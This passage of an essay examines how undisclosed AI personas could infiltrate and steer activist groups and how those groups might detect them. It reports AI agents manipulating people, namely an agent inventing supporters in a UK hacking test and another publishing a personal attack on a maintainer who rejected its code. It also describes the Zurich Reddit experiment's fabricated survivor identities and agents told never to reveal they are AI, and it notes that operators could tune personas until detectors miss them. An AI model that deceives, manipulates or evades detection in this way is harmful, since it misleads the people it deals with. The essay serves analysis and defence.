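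AISI observed a few events in an unusual setting and says it cannot yet estimate how likely they are elsewhere. A hacking competition invites trickery more than taking minutes for a tenants' association does. Anthropic also limits Mythos 5 to an invitation-only programme for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI has searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

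The missing filters may matter less for manipulation than for malicious code. They were designed to block hacking, and it isn't clear that they would stop an agent from inventing three supporters for a harmless proposal. AISI did not test that, and the replays and simulated challenges all involved hacking.

Anthropic describes a related case from outside a laboratory test. A volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Anthropic calls the agent autonomous, but an autonomous agent can still have hostile instructions from its operator. The AISI case is better evidence of manipulation that nobody ordered, because AISI published the instructions.

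## Experiments that placed undisclosed AI among people

The maintainer who turned down Mythos 5's code was one person judging one newcomer. An experiment can repeat that kind of encounter hundreds of times and compare it with what people do when no AI is present. University of Zurich researchers ran the best-known of these experiments on Reddit users without telling them. Other teams recruited paid volunteers and put AI agents among them.

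### The Zurich accounts on r/changemyview

r/changemyview is a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its writer a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich researchers took part through accounts that posted comments written by language models. They later decided not to publish the results, but an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method.

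Software assigned each new post at random to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the models received only the post. In the personalised treatment, they also received another model's guesses at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. For the community-style treatment, the researchers trained a model on past comments that had earned deltas. The software generated 16 possible replies to each post, and a model picked one through a knockout tournament. An account then posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. The researchers said they had read every comment to make sure it was not harmful.

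Many comments included invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one written in the voice of a male survivor of statutory rape. Another account criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

The forum's moderators later released an archive of the comments with Reddit's permission. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the archive's 1,532 comments and found that 43 per cent claimed some personal identity. About 65 per cent appealed to personal experience, but only 4 per cent to formal qualifications. These shares are approximate because a language model assigned the labels and people checked only samples of them. The paper also found disagreement or correction in 93 per cent of comments, but this is weak evidence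 of how the models tend to behave, because the forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the poster's view.

An invented experience is safer for an operator than an invented qualification, because readers can't look up an experience and asking a rape survivor for proof would seem cruel. The London officer "Vince Miller" similarly used a sad past to discourage questions.

The researchers also falsely told the model they used to guess people's characteristics that the users had "provided informed consent", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. They told it not to worry about ethics or privacy. An operator could similarly tell an agent that a group's members had agreed to its presence, and the agent might have no way to check.

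### How persuasive were the comments?

The draft covers comments on 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, leaving 478. Posters gave a delta to 18 per cent of the personalised comments, 17 per cent of the generic ones and 9 per cent of those in the community's style, compared with 3 per cent for human commenters.

The gap is large, but human commenters chose which posts to answer instead of being assigned them at random, and the 3 per cent includes offhand remarks. Careless human comments can't explain the whole gap, though, because the personalised comments also had a higher success rate than 98 per cent of the forum's most experienced persuaders.

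The deleted posts are a bigger problem, because more than half the sample disappeared and posters who stay to argue may be easier to persuade than those who delete their post and leave. The Decoder reports that the accounts received 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or just under 8 per cent. That count presumably includes comments on the posts that the researchers left out. The resulting rate is less than half the rate for generic or personalised comments, but still well above 3 per cent.

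Profiling the posters apparently added very little to the models' persuasiveness. With only about 160 posts in each treatment, the difference between 17 and 18 per cent could easily be chance. Imitating the forum's successful comments seems to have made the models less persuasive, so an infiltrator that sounds like a typical member may not change the most minds.

A delta is also only a modest success. The posters had come to the forum to have their opinions challenged, whereas activists do not usually ask strangers to argue them out of their goals. Nobody checked whether the posters still held the new view a month later or acted on it.

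### What members missed and Reddit caught

According to the draft, the forum's users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. Some may have suspected it but kept quiet because of the forum's strict civility rules.

Reddit detected the accounts better than the forum's members did. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, a Washington Post article, that the researchers had tried to launch 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 of them were "shadow-banned", meaning they could still read the forum but other users could not see their posts. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became known. The company didn't say how, but a platform can see technical details that ordinary members cannot,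 such as where an account logs in from.

The bans did not stop the experiment. The 13 remaining accounts completed it by posting about 10 to 15 comments a day, among roughly 7,000 from everyone else. Reddit said it had not known that the accounts were part of an experiment, and the moderators learned this only when the researchers told them afterwards.

### Consent and the response

The moderators announced the experiment to the forum on 26 April 2025. They said the researchers had not asked them beforehand and that "if they had, we would have declined". The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. In a note quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised for breaking this rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They also told members that people behave differently when they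 know someone is trying to persuade them, and that real manipulators would not warn anyone.

The University of Zurich told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reports that this advice was not legally binding and that the researchers did not follow it. The moderators, quoted in Search Engine Journal, also alleged that the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, but that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

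The university gave the study's leader a formal warning. It at first told the moderators that the risks had been minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, but the researchers then voluntarily decided not to publish. The university promised stricter reviews and an investigation, but the outcome of the investigation does not seem to have been made public. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands.

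The researchers' defence has some merit. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that deception can be justified in research of high social value, although she thought this team should have engaged with the community. But Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers have to tell participants about a study's risks, even when the risks are low.

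The researchers could realistically have asked the moderators for permission without alerting individual members, because the moderators regularly help researchers who approach them first. The moderators would have refused this study, and the researchers are in effect arguing that this refusal should not have counted.

Some of the harm came from the announcement. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Gary Marx had seen movements lose trust in a similar way after learning about informants. But keeping quiet would have left the members deceived, so once the researchers had run the experiment, nobody could avoid both harms.

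### Could people recognise an AI teammate?

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, directly measured whether people recognized the AI. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants consented to a study of online collaboration, and the researchers told them about the AI afterward.

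Participants talked by text in groups of three for ten minutes. They ranked items for surviving a crash in the cold, discussed whom a self-driving car should save, or invented a film plot. Some groups were entirely human, and others included one or two AI agents. Every group member appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. The agents wrote casually, made occasional mistakes and were instructed never to reveal that they were AI. They checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of replying each time.

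Afterwards, 786 participants judged whether each of their two teammates was human or AI, or said they were not sure. They answered "AI" in 217 of the 685 judgments about AI teammates, a hit rate of 31.7 per cent, and in 245 of the 887 judgments about human teammates, a false-alarm rate of 27.6 per cent.

A hit rate alone is a poor measure of skill, because someone who calls everyone an AI will score 100 per cent. Psychologists therefore use a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which also takes the false-alarm rate into account. It assumes that every teammate seems machine-like to some degree, and that these impressions form one bell curve for humans and another for AI agents. The judge answers "AI" when the impression passes a threshold. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A more suspicious judge has a lower threshold, which raises both the hit rate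 and the false-alarm rate but leaves d′ unchanged.

The formula is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. That point is −0.476 for 31.7 per cent and −0.595 for 27.6 per cent, so d′ = −0.476 − (−0.595) = 0.119, or about 0.12.

A d′ of 0 would mean that people could not tell AI from humans. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.007 to 0.257, so the participants may have done no better than chance. Even if 0.12 is exactly right, a judge who saw equal numbers of humans and AI agents and favoured neither answer would be correct only about 52 per cent of the time. With a d′ of 1, the same judge would be correct 69 per cent of the time.

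About one in six answers were "not sure", and these count here as failures to say "AI". Excluding them barely changes d′. Participants who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge were not reliably better at the task, and neither were younger or more educated participants.

### Software reading the same conversations

Participants often said they had taken someone for an AI because of quick replies, smooth writing or phrases that sounded scripted, but these signs were unreliable. In groups with two humans and one agent, the agents' messages differed from the humans' mainly in having fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. Participants were less likely to suspect teammates who wrote in a conversational style, even though the agents' messages scored as more conversational than the humans'.

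Yan and colleagues then trained a statistical model on features of the conversations. In 149 groups of two humans and one agent, it identified the agent 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. It was about as accurate without any information about timing. The participants had therefore seen enough evidence to identify the agents, but they didn't know what to look for.

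The software had advantages that a community would lack. The researchers had trained it on labelled conversations with agents built in the same way, and it only had to pick one member from a group known to contain one AI. It might do much worse with an unfamiliar agent or in a group with no AI. An operator could also run similar software on its own personas and adjust their writing until the software no longer detected them.

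### Supportive and contrarian teammates

The agents affected their groups even though few people recognised them. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) had already reported these effects. The two papers appear to describe the same experiment, with 905 participants in the earlier analysis, so their similar detection rates don't confirm each other.

The researchers told some agents to be supportive, by encouraging others and looking for agreement, and other agents to be contrarian, by questioning assumptions and raising objections. After the discussion, participants answered questions about psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up or make a mistake without being punished. Two people who did not know which groups contained AI rated the quality of each discussion.

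In groups with two humans, a contrarian agent lowered psychological safety by about two-thirds of a standard deviation compared with all-human groups, and lowered discussion quality by slightly more. A supportive agent raised discussion quality by about 0.6 of a standard deviation but had no clear effect on safety. The main results held when the researchers accounted for how well participants had recognised the AI.

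On the survival task, which had a correct answer, people who had worked with a contrarian agent improved their own rankings more than people in all-human groups. Being contradicted may have been unpleasant but useful. The FBI told its informants among American Communists to keep raising controversial questions, and this experiment suggests an AI agent could make a discussion tense in a similar way within ten minutes.

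The experiment doesn't show that an AI would be better in this role than a person. No human participants had secret instructions to be contrarian, so the effects may come from having any argumentative teammate. That may not matter much to a group trying to protect itself, because an operator can supply one far more cheaply with software.

### How agents changed what a group agreed on

A ten-minute discussion is too short for a group to develop its own habits. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied how such habits form over 40 rounds of a description game. Each session had 24 players. In every round, software paired them at random and showed them all the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. Each player described it in one sentence, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Human players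 earned more money for higher scores, so they had a reason to settle on a common description.

Participants knew that any partner might be an AI, but not how many agents there were. Software scored how similar in meaning all the players' final descriptions were. A score of 1 would mean that everyone had written the same sentence.

| Share of agents | Humans and agents | Final agreement | Change from all-human group |
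|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 and 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 and 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 and 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 and 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

A few agents seem to have helped the humans agree. When agents made up a third or half of the group, humans and agents favoured different descriptions and agreement fell. Agreement recovered when agents made up 75 per cent of the group, but the group settled on the agents' kind of description. Human-led groups tended to see a creature or a scene in the shape, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the agent-led group listed parts, with words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

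The people in that last group were not especially happy with the result, and agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did. An outsider who looked only at how well the players agreed with each other would have missed this dissatisfaction. In most of the sessions, participants were also less willing to adopt a sentence from a partner they took for an AI. This reluctance disappeared when agents were the large majority, perhaps because the agents' wording had become the normal way to describe the shape.

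### Early adaptation and later persistence

The agents started with an advantage because they all ran on the same model and wrote similar descriptions from the first round, while the humans' descriptions varied much more. In the first 20 rounds, humans borrowed more from their partners than agents did. Both groups changed less in the last 20 rounds, but the agents were steadier throughout. When there were enough agents, the humans were adjusting to many partners whose descriptions were already similar.

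Chen and colleagues kept agents at a third of the group and varied the agents' instructions to see which behaviour mattered. Telling agents to copy their partners more did not significantly change overall agreement, but it reduced the agents' influence on the ideas in the final description. Telling agents to stick to their own wording lowered agreement by a further 9.6 per cent and more than doubled the agents' influence on ideas relative to their influence on vocabulary.

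Chen and colleagues concluded that influential agents need to adapt early, so that others can find common ground with them, and persist later, so that the group settles near their position. They inferred this order from agents that leaned toward either adapting or persisting throughout, and did not test agents told to adapt for 20 rounds and then hold firm.

The exact percentages should also be read with caution, because the number of human participants implies only one session for each share of agents. A lucky description in the first few rounds can spread through a whole group, so another session with eight agents might have gone differently. The model matters too. When the researchers repeated the one-third condition with a smaller model, agreement reached 0.725 instead of 0.534, because the smaller model did not keep its descriptions consistent enough to pull the humans towards them.

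### Committed minorities and the 25 per cent threshold

Other researchers have asked how small a group can overturn a convention that everyone else follows. The members of such a group, called a committed minority, always promote the same alternative. In a 2011 computer simulation by Jierui Xie and colleagues, a committed minority of about 10 per cent of the population was enough.

Damon Centola and colleagues tested the idea on people in 2018. Online groups of 20 to 30 first settled on a name for a face in a photograph, earning money when partners chose the same one. Confederates of the researchers then pushed a different name. When they made up less than about a quarter of a group, they failed to replace the old name, but at around 25 per cent the rest of the group began to switch. Such a change is called a tipping point because one or two extra people can decide the outcome. Centola's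 team expected the threshold to vary with how much of their past experience people considered.

In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues had language models play a similar game with one another. The models developed shared names without being told to agree as a group, and a committed minority of agents could overturn those names. The minority needed to be much larger for some models than for others.

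Chen's agents made up a third of the group, well above 25 per cent, but unlike Centola's confederates they disrupted agreement instead of bringing the group round to a phrase of their own. They had instructions to earn points, which meant matching their partners, and had no shared phrase to promote. The group also had no settled convention to overturn. The operator of an AI swarm could easily give every persona the same phrase, which would make the swarm more like Centola's confederates.

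In a group with 30 real members, ten such personas would make up a quarter of the total. Ten newcomers would stand out in a group that meets in somebody's kitchen, but probably not in an open online channel. A group with a smaller share of personas would still not be safe, because the threshold applies to replacing a shared habit by repetition, and other kinds of steering need far fewer people. In San Diego, one informant's remark turned activists against the draft counsellor.

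### From paid strangers to friends with a cause

The laboratory participants were strangers with little at stake except their payment. They lost nothing by calling a shape "triangle" instead of "rabbit", and could earn more by doing so. Members of a tenants' association who have fought an eviction together would have good reason to resist a newcomer who wanted to change their demands, and could discuss the change with each other first. They might give way more easily over the wording of a leaflet. Chen's game is probably a better guide to small choices like that than to a group's goals.

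It is harder to say whether friends would be better at recognising an AI. Ten minutes leaves little time to notice that someone tells contradictory stories or never comes to anything in person. Over several months, members would have more evidence, but they might also grow fond of the persona and stop looking for it. Lasse Collin worked with "Jia Tan" for more than two years without publicly raising any suspicion.

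Activists are also more likely than Yan's participants to expect infiltrators. A warning would probably make people answer "AI" more often for both humans and agents. Their ability to tell the two apart (d′) would improve only if they also learned which signs to trust, and those signs may change with the next model.

The Zurich experiment took place in a real community, but the accounts hardly formed relationships there. The archive contains 1,532 comments on 1,515 posts, so an account almost never commented twice on the same post. None of these experiments followed an undisclosed agent as it worked with the same people for months, or measured its effect on a real group's goals or tactics.

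Running that experiment in secret would repeat what the Zurich team did, but on people with more to lose. Researchers could instead ask a campaign group to agree that some new members over the next year may be AI. But the group would then be watching for AI, unlike most groups.

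## How movements found infiltrators, and whether the methods work on AI

Activists have usually exposed infiltrators by checking something hard to fake, such as a birth certificate, or by learning the truth from somebody on the police side. They have seldom done it by noticing something odd in conversation, and most people in the laboratory also failed to recognise an AI teammate that way.

Whether these methods still work depends on how the AI takes part and whether the group meets in person. An AI persona exists only as an account. A person relaying AI text has a real name and face but posts or repeats what a model has written, perhaps for pay. In groups that meet only online, members have little except each other's accounts to judge by. The table roughly rates the older methods in each case.

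| Method | AI persona | Person relaying AI text | Group that meets only online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching | Works if the voucher has met the newcomer | Fails | Weak |
| Meeting in person | Works | Fails | Unavailable unless some members can meet |
| Records and life history | Works in part | Mostly fails | Difficult if members use pseudonyms |
| Unexplained money or free time | Weak | Sometimes works | Weak |
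| Comparing leaks with who knew | Works if few people knew | Works if few people knew | Works if few people knew |
| Defectors | Rare, but one could expose many personas | Works if the person confesses | Works |
| Leaked or released files | Works, usually late | Works, usually late | Works, usually late |

### Vouching and meeting in person

Vouching means admitting a newcomer only when existing members say they know the person, so its reliability depends on how well they know them. *Stop Huntin' Sheep* (2014), a pamphlet by Sirens of Violent Storm, grew out of two police infiltrations of anarchist networks in Ontario before the 2010 G20 summit. It asks readers to write down how they met each comrade, who introduced them, and whether people they trust can confirm that person's history. Readers then map who lives and works with whom. The map may show that someone active in several projects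 has only weak personal ties to anyone, but it would also help any infiltrator who found it.

Vouching has a mixed record. It failed with Mickey Windecker in Denver, and an informant who was already a genuine member can easily find people to vouch for them. Infiltrators can also bring in people of their own to back them up. According to *The Fifteen Questions we work with* (Salmon and Lubbers, 2015), the British officer "Lynn Watson" introduced several boyfriends to her activist friends. Salmon and Lubbers belong to the Undercover Research Group, which investigates suspected officers, and they treat such visitors as extras who helped support a cover story.

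The accounts that vouch for an AI persona could be sock puppets, so vouching protects a group from software only if the chain of introductions leads back to someone who has met the newcomer in person. Having talked with the newcomer for a year is not enough, because an AI persona can do that too.

Meeting in person did little to expose the British officers, some of whom shared activists' homes for years, but it is probably the best single protection against an AI persona, because software can't attend. Members of an online group could get much of the benefit by meeting in twos and threes. Meeting won't reveal whether someone who attends is relaying a model's suggestions. A refusal to meet is weak evidence on its own, since illness, distance, caring for a relative or fear of the police can keep a genuine member away.

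### Records and life stories

Salmon and Lubbers based their questions on officers whom activists had already exposed. They ask whether anyone has met the suspect's family or friends from before, whether the suspect's home looks lived in, and whether they can do the job they claim to have. Mark Jenner, for example, said he was a professional joiner but couldn't fit a kitchen. In the cases they had studied, officers typically stayed four or five years, then left abruptly, often by going abroad or faking a breakdown, and cut off all contact.

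An outside institution can sometimes confirm whether a person's story is true. *Stop Huntin' Sheep* says that checking whether "Brenda Dougherty" was really a student at the local university in Guelph, Ontario, could have exposed her as an undercover officer in September 2009. The pamphlet's other example is less convincing. Before a G20 summit in Pittsburgh, organisers gave a surprise questionnaire to everyone at a meeting. One person couldn't answer adequately, was told to leave and disappeared from the network. A shy newcomer might also have disappeared after being humiliated in that way.

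Unlike Mark Kennedy, an AI persona has no passport to find, and its invented name may match no records. Missing records would be suspicious for someone who claims to be a local teacher, and a call to the school might help check the claim. They would mean little in a group where everyone uses a pseudonym. Someone who relays AI text under their own name would pass these checks, because their birth certificate and job are real.

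In 2015 Salmon and Lubbers thought social media were making it harder for an infiltrator to arrive without a traceable past, although they knew that police were looking into "online legends", or invented online histories. A long posting history is weaker evidence of a real past now that a model can write one. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) points out that advertisers can buy old Reddit accounts, so an account's age doesn't prove much either.

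### Money and free time

Undercover officers often had a vehicle, ready cash and a job that took them away for weeks. Activists could notice this because most of them were short of money and had to be at work in the morning. A person paid to relay AI text might give themselves away in the same way.

An AI persona doesn't need a van, so the closest comparable clue is how much free time it seems to have. A volunteer who answers at four in the morning and takes on every task might be software, but could also be a person who sleeps badly and is out of work. Quick replies don't reliably identify an agent either. When Yan and colleagues analysed all their groups together and allowed for other features of the messages, slow replies were the better sign of an agent. That result reflects how they set up their agents, and another operator's agents might reply faster.

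Salmon and Lubbers also ask whether the suspect goes out of their way to be helpful. Undercover officers did, but so do the people who keep most campaigns running. Helpfulness can add to a case that already has stronger evidence, but it would be a bad reason to start one.

### Comparing leaks with who knew

Burtsev identified Azef partly by asking who had known about every plan that failed. This method works only if the leak has a visible result, such as an arrest, and few people knew the secret. It is the only older method that members could use equally well in all three cases, because it doesn't depend on whether the suspect is a person or software, or on whether the group has ever met.

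Members can easily misuse this method. The FBI informant in San Diego applied it only to the draft counsellor, when everyone else who knew should also have been a suspect. In a channel with 200 members, everybody has read the plan, so a leak rules nobody out. The leak may not even have come from a member, because people lose phones and forward screenshots. An AI persona meant to steer the group might also never cause a visible leak.

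### Defectors and files

Some of the best evidence has come from people who had worked for the police. Bakai and Lopukhin helped to expose Azef. The former British undercover officer Peter Francis became a whistleblower and called his old colleagues "professional liars", according to the University of Warwick's *Documenting and navigating the Spycops Scandal*. Software won't confess out of guilt, but the people who build, sell or supervise it might. One engineer could expose every persona a company runs, whereas an officer usually knows only some colleagues. Someone relaying AI text could also confess, but may not know who is giving the instructions.

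Asking suspects outright is unreliable. Salmon and Lubbers call it a myth that undercover officers could not deny being police, since some even joked about it. Yan's agents had instructions never to reveal that they were AI.

Files can identify infiltrators whom nobody suspected. The Okhrana's archives settled the argument about Malinovsky, and the British inquiry has released thousands of once-secret documents, which the Undercover Research Group has been organising into a public database since 2023. Sirens of a Violent Storm mention a freedom-of-information request on the east coast that revealed an active informant. Activists then narrowed down the suspects and watched one until they had confirmation. More often, the identification comes years too late. The Undercover Research Group's *Was My Friend a Spycop?* explains that there is no public list of undercover officers and that proof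 takes a long process of research and elimination.

Public records also revealed Overwatch's sample personas, but to identify infiltrators, a group would need the names of the accounts in use. A private company or a foreign government has no duty to answer a records request from the people it is deceiving.

### Text classifiers

Yan's text classifier, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a piece of text, nearly always picked the agent out of a group of three. Given one randomly chosen agent and one randomly chosen human, it rated the agent as more AI-like about 98 per cent of the time.

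Neither result shows how many innocent people its method would flag in a real group. A group that doesn't know whether it has any agents must set a threshold score and investigate everyone above it. A lower threshold catches more agents but also flags more innocent people, and the best threshold may differ between groups.

Classifiers are one of the few methods that might detect a person relaying AI text, since they examine the writing whether or not a human sends it. But many honest members use a model to translate a message or correct their grammar. A classifier can't distinguish a paid infiltrator from a volunteer who is nervous about writing in a second language, so it would probably cast most suspicion on people who already find it hard to take part. A group would also have to run its private conversations through the classifier, which is a serious risk if an outside company operates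 it.

### Detecting coordinated accounts

Platforms look for accounts that behave too much alike, using data that a protest group lacks, such as what each account does elsewhere on the site. Even so, some of the Zurich accounts escaped Reddit's bans.

Schroeder and colleagues call the traces that AI swarms leave "imperfect fingerprints", and warn that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts. After a police shooting, hundreds of people may join a channel, copy the same slogan and post at the same hour. A detector that flags this activity could silence a protest on its busiest day. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run detectors continuously, submit them to public audits, and tell people promptly when their accounts are flagged so that they can object.

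They present detection mainly as a way to make manipulation more expensive. Detection is most useful against an AI swarm and does little against a single persona or a person who posts AI text from an ordinary account.

### Live video

A video call is the obvious substitute for meeting in person, but it is a less reliable check than it was because programs can now convincingly alter a face or voice in real time. Yan and colleagues tested only text and say that the results might differ with voice or video. There seems to be no comparable published experiment on whether members of a group would recognise an AI on a live call, so there is no reliable estimate of how often they would.

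A video call would still stop a text-only persona like most of those in the documented cases. It wouldn't stop a relayer, who has a real face to show. Groups worried about software can also easily forget that a call shows every participant's face to all the others. If one participant is an ordinary police informant, the police can get a recording of the group's members.

### Credentials that prove an account has a person

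Reddit asks users to prove they are human only when it suspects their accounts, Novaknown reports, and X makes flagged accounts pass a test, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). A persona that attracts no suspicion is therefore never tested. Some tests are also out of date. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that passes every challenge in a widely used picture test with no more attempts than a person needs.

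A personhood credential is supposed to prove that a real person stands behind an account without revealing which person. World, a private project, scans people's irises and says it has verified about 18 million people. Porcelli instead proposes using the digital identity wallets that every EU country is due to offer by the end of December 2026. The wallet would show an organisation, called the issuer, that its owner has a valid state identity, without disclosing a name. The owner's browser would then mathematically disguise random numbers and send them to the issuer to sign. Once the browser removed the disguise, each signed number would be a token that the issuer couldn't recognise. A website could check the signature and admit the user, but neither the website nor the issuer could tell from the token who the user was.

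The issuer would give out only a limited number of tokens in each period, which could hinder an AI swarm. If each person could have only one identity on a site, someone running a hundred personas would need a hundred people. Porcelli acknowledges that current wallets can't enforce the one-identity rule. They let a user delete one pseudonym and create another, so the token limit applies to each pseudonym rather than each person, and a determined person could collect several allowances.

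Even a perfect credential would show only that a person vouches for an account. Porcelli says a machine may have written the content. Someone relaying AI text would pass, as would an officer who used their own credential for one AI persona. People can also rent out their proofs, and a site can't tell a rented token from one the owner has lent to their own software. Users of Idena, an earlier system that had people take tests simultaneously, rented out their keys to "puppeteers".

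Credentials would therefore make it harder to fill an online group with sock puppets, but would be much less effective against one patient infiltrator. They might be least effective against the police, because *Stop Huntin' Sheep* describes deep undercover officers with false government documents, and a government that issues those could presumably issue a false digital identity too.

### What protesters lose by proving who they are

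A group that demands real names is harder for AI personas to infiltrate, but it gives any human infiltrator a reliable membership list. People who could lose a job, a visa or their freedom for joining may stay away. Schroeder and colleagues warn that real-name rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, and that millions of people online have no identity documents. They prefer systems that verify people but let them post anonymously, and that repeat the checks to make stolen accounts less useful.

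Porcelli's design is of this kind and protects anonymity quite well, though not completely. A government that ran the issuer, or obtained its records, could learn which people held proofs and how often they renewed them, but it couldn't learn from the tokens what they read. It could also cancel someone's identity and so stop them from getting new tokens. A list of proof holders is harmless if it includes most of the country, but much less so if only members of protest forums need proofs.

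Measures against bots can reduce anonymity even when they don't ask for a name. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) reports that Reddit plans to make people log in before they can read anything, partly to curb automated traffic. Someone who only wants to find out on Reddit when a march starts would then need an account.

### How many people a test would accuse

A detection method with a respectable hit rate can still accuse mostly innocent people, because a group usually has many more genuine members than infiltrators. Take an online group of 200 accounts, of which 5 are AI and 195 are people. If its members are as good at spotting AI as Yan's participants were, and each account receives one judgement, the expected results are:

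- AI accounts flagged: 5 × 0.317 = 1.6, or about 2
- people flagged: 195 × 0.276 = 53.8, or about 54

Only about 3 per cent of the flagged accounts would be AI, compared with 2.5 per cent of all accounts. Because d′ is close to zero, the group would have learned almost nothing about which accounts are AI. It would also have put more than a quarter of its real members under suspicion.

Relying on the group's best judges might help if some members are better at this than others. Yan and colleagues found no sign of a skilled minority, but each participant judged only two teammates, far too few to show whether any one person was good at it.

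A much better tool would give different results. The table is based on a hypothetical one that flags 95 per cent of AI accounts and 2 per cent of people. These rates are illustrative, and no one has shown that a classifier achieves them in protest groups.

| Method and group | AI accounts flagged | People flagged | Chance that a flagged account is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' judgement, 5 AI accounts in 200 | 2 | 54 | 3% |
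| Assumed tool, 5 AI accounts in 200 | 5 | 4 | 55% |
| Assumed tool, 1 AI account in 200 | 1 | 4 | 19% |
| Assumed tool, no AI accounts in 200 | 0 | 4 | 0% |

The tool finds nearly all of the AI accounts, but almost half of the accounts it flags belong to people. In a group with no AI accounts, it would still flag four members, and the group couldn't tell from the result that all its members were people. Running the tool again might not help, because if it flags someone for a cheerful tone and wide vocabulary, it will probably do so every time.

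A flag can still be a reason to look further. Someone could quietly ask trusted members whether they have met any of the nine flagged people, which might clear most of the genuine ones in an afternoon. If the group expelled all nine, it would lose four volunteers.

### The Republic of New Africa

The political scientist Christian Davenport studied what fear of informants did to the Republic of New Africa, a Black separatist organisation founded in Detroit in 1968. It wanted to form an independent nation from five American states. Davenport used about ten thousand pages of police files, press reports and the group's own records to follow its meetings and actions day by day around five important events.

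One of these was a police raid on a meeting at New Bethel Baptist Church in March 1969, after someone shot two officers, killing one. *When Separatists Separate* (Davenport, 2014) describes how the raid brought the group new support, even from organisations that disliked it. The damage came more slowly, as police used informants and surveillance against its members and several went on trial. The group's exiled president, Robert F. Williams, returned in September but was preoccupied with avoiding extradition. The group then split between two brothers, Imari and Gaidi Obadele, who disagreed about what to do next.

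Overall, Davenport found that arrests and raids usually reduced activity only for a while, but that members' fear of infiltration and surveillance weakened the group considerably. He thought this fear may have done more harm than the arrests and raids. He also found that the group had made itself vulnerable. It couldn't deliver the new nation it had promised, and it had prepared members for open attacks but not for informers in their meetings. Both failures reduced trust, and the police then exploited the lack of it.

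This evidence comes from one unusually well-documented organisation, whose leaders might have quarrelled without any informants. Still, what it shows about preparation may matter for groups facing AI. Davenport argues that an unexpected kind of repression disrupts a group more than a larger amount of the kind it expected. Activists who have learned to look for a man with a van and no relatives may be badly prepared for a helpful online account run by AI.

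### When the suspicion is wrong

The harm also affects individuals. Cunningham and Noakes (2008), in *What if she's from the FBI?*, argue that research on surveillance had focused on organisations and neglected what activists go through, including emotional harm. This harm can occur without an actual infiltrator. Salmon and Lubbers ask anyone who republishes their questions to include the accompanying warnings, because unconfirmed gossip can destroy a group whether or not the police are in it.

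Nobody knows how often activists accuse the wrong person. CrimethInc.'s *Is S/he an Informant?* mentions only a few mistakes, but says one had "devastating consequences" and blames a lack of evidence and experience. To show how little an accusation can rest on, *Stop Huntin' Sheep* gives an imaginary example in which someone decides that a woman is a police officer because of her clothes and a question about a demonstration.

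Sterling (2020), who runs a technology charity and was at the Standing Rock pipeline protests of 2016 and 2017, says that after a wrong accusation the movement loses the person's skills, other members take sides, and the plans they were making together may collapse. An FBI agent who was snitch-jacketing someone would have hoped for the same results. At Standing Rock, a small circle of people who trusted one another tried to prevent such mistakes with a light-hearted exercise. Each described one recent worry, and the others said whether they had noticed the same thing and whether it seemed serious or just ordinary bad behaviour. This kept one person's bad impression from immediately becoming a rumour.

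An accusation of being a bot is in one way easier to disprove than an accusation of being an informant. The San Diego draft counsellor had no way to disprove the charge, but a member mistaken for a bot can turn up to a meeting. In a group that meets only online, though, the accused may have to give up their anonymity to clear their name, and showing their face wouldn't prove that they wrote their own messages. An AI persona could also make the accusation, and would have 54 plausible targets.

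## Rules that limit an infiltrator nobody has identified

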